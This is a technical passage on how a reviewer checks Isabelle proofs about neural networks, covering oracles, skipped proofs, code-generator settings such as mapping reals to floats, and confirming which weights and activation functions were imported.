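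In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) implemented a checker of this kind in the prover Imandra. They chose exact arithmetic because rounding errors can make a verifier's result unreliable. They had specified the checker's correctness conditions and begun to verify them, and were still working on the checker's speed. The abstract gives no network sizes or times.

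### Which times would be comparable

A stopwatch would measure something different in each system:

| Work | Main task | Arithmetic | What happens outside the timed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brucker and Stell, with `eval` | Evaluate an imported network on given inputs | Exact fractions | Training |
| Aleksandrov and Völlinger | Turn a network into one piecewise affine function | Real numbers | Training |
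| George and colleagues | Run a network, compute bounds or check certificates | Floats, intervals or exact numbers | Possibly the search for a certificate |
| Desmartin and colleagues | Check a verifier's proof for a range of inputs | Exact real numbers | The search for the proof |

The time for a single evaluation in Isabelle is not directly comparable with the time to check a range proof in Imandra, because the evaluation covers one input and the proof covers infinitely many. Even for the same range, the time to check a finished proof excludes the verifier's search, while the time for interval refinement in Isabelle includes the search for suitable boxes. The time for a TorchLean run with floats on a graphics processor is not comparable with any of these, since the run produces outputs but no theorem.

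The compass network would be a reasonable common test. It has published weights and only 39 multiplications, and the Coq definition also covers it because it has no jumps. Each system could prove that the north-west image keeps its class with noise of 0.1. Interval analysis succeeds at this noise level without dividing the range, so no system would benefit from choosing boxes better. The test would compare the provers' basic checking times, but comparing how they handle case splits would require a second network with a few dozen ReLU neurons.

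## Judging a finished proof

An assessor in a certification project who receives a finished Isabelle theory about a network can rebuild it to confirm that Isabelle accepts the proofs. The assessor must still determine what the theorems state, how much software outside the kernel they depend on, and whether they describe the right network.

Blasum and colleagues wrote recommendations for people who evaluate Isabelle proofs, with separate sections on ML code, on axioms and bogus proofs, and on external provers. A network needs further checks because its weights and activation functions come from files outside the theory.

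### Read the statement and its inputs

The name of a theorem has no logical meaning, so the reviewer should read the statement and look up every definition in it. For example, the command `thm classify_as_def` displays the definition of `classify_as`.

The assumptions need as much attention as the conclusion. In Isabelle, the range from 0.96 to 1 is `{0.96..1.00}`. If someone swapped the bounds and wrote `{1.00..0.96}`, the range would be empty. No image could then meet the assumption, and the simplifier could prove any conclusion, even that the image belongs to two classes at once. The reviewer can rule this out by proving that the clean image meets all the assumptions.

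A range may also be unsuitable for the application. The grid network's range lemmas cover pixel values between 0 and 1. If the camera software delivers values from 0 to 255, a black pixel has the value 255 and the lemmas do not apply to it.

### List the oracles with `thm_oracles`

The command `thm_oracles`, followed by one or more theorem names, prints the oracles those theorems depend on. Makarius (2019) explains in *oracle/thm dependencies for class instantiations* that the command follows all indirect dependencies. If a theorem uses a lemma proved with `eval`, the command lists the oracle for that theorem too.

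| Output | What the reviewer should conclude |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The kernel derived the theorem without an oracle |
| `holds_by_evaluation` | The theorem depends on `eval`, so the code generator's settings matter |
| The oracle of `normalization` or `approximation` | The theorem depends on the programs behind that method |
| `Pure.skip_proofs` | Someone skipped a proof, and the theorem is not established |
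| Any other name | The reviewer has to find and read the ML code that defines the oracle |

The last case is serious because any theory can define an oracle. According to Isabelle's reference manual, the system guarantees only that an oracle's statements are well formed, so an oracle could return "0 = 1" as a theorem.

The command does not list axioms. A user can add one with `axiomatization`, so the reviewer should search the source for this word too.

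`thm_oracles` may also miss a `sorry` in the proof of a code equation. An oracle such as the one behind `eval` creates its theorem from a program's answer without recording the proofs of the program's equations, so `thm_oracles` would probably print only `holds_by_evaluation`. The reviewer can display the code equations behind a constant with `code_thms` and run `thm_oracles` on any that the project added.

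### Look for skipped proofs

Isabelle normally accepts `sorry` only during interactive work or when the user has enabled the `quick_and_dirty` option. The reference manual, as wenzelm (2019) revised it in *added command 'thm_oracles'*, describes facts proved with `sorry` as not the real thing and refers readers to `thm_oracles`.

A network can also contain skipped proofs if the user imported it in the library's `sorry` mode. The word `sorry` then appears only in a setting such as `nn_proof_mode = sorry`, perhaps far from the theorem. In this mode, the library calls Isabelle's function for skipping proofs with the argument `true`, which normally means that the user is working interactively. A successful build without `quick_and_dirty` therefore probably doesn't rule out `sorry` mode, so the reviewer should rely on `thm_oracles`.

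Only theorems that use the skipped proof have the mark. After the compass network is imported in `sorry` mode, the mark should appear for the lemma about inputs with nine entries but not for a classification that `eval` computes directly from the definitions.

If `Pure.skip_proofs` appears, the reviewer can use `Thm_Deps.all_oracles` to find the statement Isabelle accepted without proof. According to Isabelle's implementation manual, this function returns the statement and the oracle's name, as long as proof recording was at level 1 or higher when the oracle ran.

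The `skip` mode produces no theorem, so it leaves no such mark. The reviewer can detect it by trying to display the network's theorem whose name ends in `_axioms` in Isabelle. If Isabelle returns an error, no theorem with that name proves the network well formed.

### Inspect the code generator's settings

If a theorem depends on `eval`, the reviewer should search the theory and everything it imports for `code_printing`. This command replaces an Isabelle type or function with one from the target language, which for `eval` is ML. Isabelle doesn't check that the two behave alike.

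Isabelle's own library contains an example of a dangerous replacement. Aransay, Divasón and colleagues (2022), in *Code_Real_Approx_By_Float*, map exact real numbers to machine floats:

| In Isabelle | In the generated ML program |
|---|---|
| The type `real` | Floating-point numbers |
| Addition | `Real.+` |
| Equality | `Real.==` |
| The cosine | `Math.cos` |
| The number π | `Math.pi` |

Each line looks reasonable, but π is irrational and `Math.pi` is only the nearest float, about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ too small. Half of it is slightly less than π/2, so its cosine is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. The theory ends with this proof:

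1. cos(π/2) = 0, by a theorem from Isabelle's library.
2. cos(π/2) ≠ 0, by `eval`.
3. Therefore `False`.

Every statement follows from `False`, including that every image shows a horizontal line. Aransay and colleagues demonstrate the contradiction on purpose. The file opens with a warning that the theory is inconsistent and that its only legitimate use is generating code.

The same thing can happen without π, for example in a neuron with two inputs, weights of 1, a bias of −0.3 and the binary step. For the inputs 0.1 and 0.2, the exact sum is 0, so the neuron returns 0. With 64-bit floats, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3, so the sum is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the neuron returns 1. If the theory imported this neuron, the simplifier would prove that the output is 0, and `eval` would prove that it is 1.

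Brucker knows this theory well, since he made a change that made the approximation more correct, according to the line history in Aransay, Divasón and colleagues (2023), but this does not mean that the network library uses it. The compass and grid theories do not import it directly, but they could still get its settings through another theory they import, so the reviewer has to check the whole chain of imports.

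A quick test is to add this line at the end of the theory:

```
lemma "(0.1::real) + 0.2 ≠ 0.3" by eval
```

The proof must fail if `eval` uses exact fractions. If it succeeds, `eval` is using floats, and the reviewer should reject every result about real numbers that depends on `eval`. The test does not detect other harmful settings, so the reviewer still needs to search for `code_printing`.

### Confirm which weights Isabelle imported

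The import command names only the JSON file, not the binary file that contains the weights. Someone could retrain the network with the same layers and replace the binary file without changing the theory or the JSON file. The reviewer should therefore compare checksums of both files with those of the deployed model.

The theory should then be rebuilt from scratch, because a saved session could still contain the old weights. The library's ML code finds and reads the binary file without the theory mentioning it, so Isabelle may not detect that the file has changed.

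A file's name is weak evidence of which network it contains. For example, the University of Exeter's *TensorFlow_Import* exports the compass network to a file called `nor_model_transformed`. It is safer to display the definitions with `thm compass.layer_defs` and compare some numbers with the weights that Python prints for the deployed model. For the imported compass network, the first hidden neuron's bias should be about 0.00708.

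The reviewer also needs to check which network the theorem is about. The compass theory for lists defines `compass.NeuralNet`, which comes from the import, and `m_NeuralNet`, which Brucker and Stell wrote by hand with different weights. A correct theorem about `m_NeuralNet` would be no evidence about the trained model.

### Confirm the activation function

The command `thm compass.φ_compass.simps` displays the functions in the compass network's activation table. The reviewer compares them with the `activation` entries in the JSON file and with the Python code that trained the network.

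A proof falls short if the imported network uses a Taylor approximation of the sigmoid or softmax where the TensorFlow network used the original function. The theorem then needs an additional proof that bounds the difference between the two. TensorFlow has no built-in Taylor approximations of these functions, so if one appears in an imported network, either someone edited the JSON file after the export or the developers trained the network with a function they wrote themselves. In the second case, the Taylor approximation is the right function to use.

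The grid network's binary step raises a similar question, since it is also missing from the library's table of TensorFlow functions. Here the imported network's outputs agree with TensorFlow's to within 0.000001 on the test inputs. This is good evidence that TensorFlow also used a step, since such close agreement would be very unlikely with a smooth function such as the sigmoid.

### Should a reviewer accept `eval`?

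One argument for accepting `eval` is the design of the code generator. According to Isabelle's code-generation manual, the generator's ordinary features cannot produce a program whose results the logic does not support, provided that its underlying theory and implementation can be trusted. Isabelle's developers have also maintained the generator for well over a decade, so someone would probably have found an error in basic arithmetic.

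The other argument is time. Rewriting is probably too slow for a network that classifies handwritten digits, so a reviewer who insisted on kernel steps would in effect exclude networks of that size.

However, the manual's assurance does not extend to settings that replace Isabelle functions with existing ML functions. It advises users to avoid writing such settings "at any cost", because they cannot be checked statically and can introduce subtle errors. For example, *Code_Real_Approx_By_Float* maps the inverse cosine to `Math.scos`, which does not exist in Standard ML, instead of `Math.acos`. This typo is harmless, because a program that uses the function will not compile. If the name had been `Math.asin`, the program would have compiled and returned wrong numbers.

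The manual also recommends that a proof procedure usually keep the settings that were in force when its developer wrote it, an approach called static evaluation. When the network library proves in `eval` mode that a network is well formed, it instead uses the settings in force at import. Brucker and Stell could make these proofs more robust by compiling the necessary code in advance.

Sometimes a user can get the speed of generated code without relying on an oracle. In one of the manual's examples, a program divides a 44-digit number by 7. The simplifier then multiplies the result by 7 and confirms that this gives the original number. The theorem depends only on the multiplication, so an error in the program could not lead to a false theorem.

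This works because checking a division is easier than carrying it out. Checking the classification of a single image is no easier than computing it, since the kernel would have to repeat the same multiplications to check a weighted sum. The approach is more promising for range proofs. A fast program could search for a suitable way to split the input range into boxes, and the kernel would only have to check those boxes.

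For large networks, it seems reasonable to accept `eval` once the settings have been checked. The importer is also unverified, and far fewer people have used it than the code generator, so it is probably more likely to contain an error. However, a comparison with TensorFlow may reveal an import error, whereas a false theorem from `eval` can contradict other theorems and let later proofs succeed when they should fail.

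For small networks, a reviewer can reasonably ask for kernel steps in the most important theorems. The compass network needs only 39 multiplications per image, so saving time is a weak reason for using `eval` on it.

### Three theorems from the library

Brucker and Stell's examples include a theorem for each of the three main proof methods. All three theorems depend on the unverified importer and describe exact arithmetic, which TensorFlow only approximates.

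| | Compass classification | Compass agreement | Grid robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | `classify_NW` | `compass_predictions` | None |
| Conclusion | The largest output is at position 0 | Each output is within 0.001 of TensorFlow's | The output is exactly `[0, 1, 0]` |
| Inputs | One image | Four test inputs | All images with x3 and x2 from 0.96 to 1 and x1 and x0 from 0 to 0.04 |
| Method | `eval` | `normalization` | `simp` |
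| Expected oracle | `holds_by_evaluation` | The one for `normalization` | Probably none |
| Further trust | The code generator and its settings | The translation to ML and back, and the origin of the predictions | Probably nothing beyond the kernel |

The classification theorem is easy to check by hand, because a separate lemma displays the nine pixels and the calculation is short. But only the theorem's name connects output position 0 with north-west, so the reviewer has to confirm this connection in the training data.

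**The agreement theorem** refers to the network as `NeuralNet`, although the theory contains two networks. It means `compass.NeuralNet`, since the proofs of the lemmas that follow unfold that definition. The reviewer also needs to know which file the theorem comes from, because the theory for matrices has a theorem with the same name and tolerance, but Brucker and Stell prove that one with `eval`. In both cases, someone has to confirm that the predictions came from the exported model, because no proof in Isabelle can establish this.

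**The robustness theorem** has no name in the source, so the reviewer has to name it before running `thm_oracles`. The command will probably print nothing, because the proof uses the network's closed form, which Brucker and Stell derive from the definitions with `auto`. However, they imported the network in `eval` mode, so `holds_by_evaluation` would appear if the simplifier used a rule that Isabelle had proved during the import.

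The corresponding theorem for matrices also uses `normalization`, so its proof probably depends on an oracle. If a project has proved the same property in both encodings, the list version is therefore better evidence.
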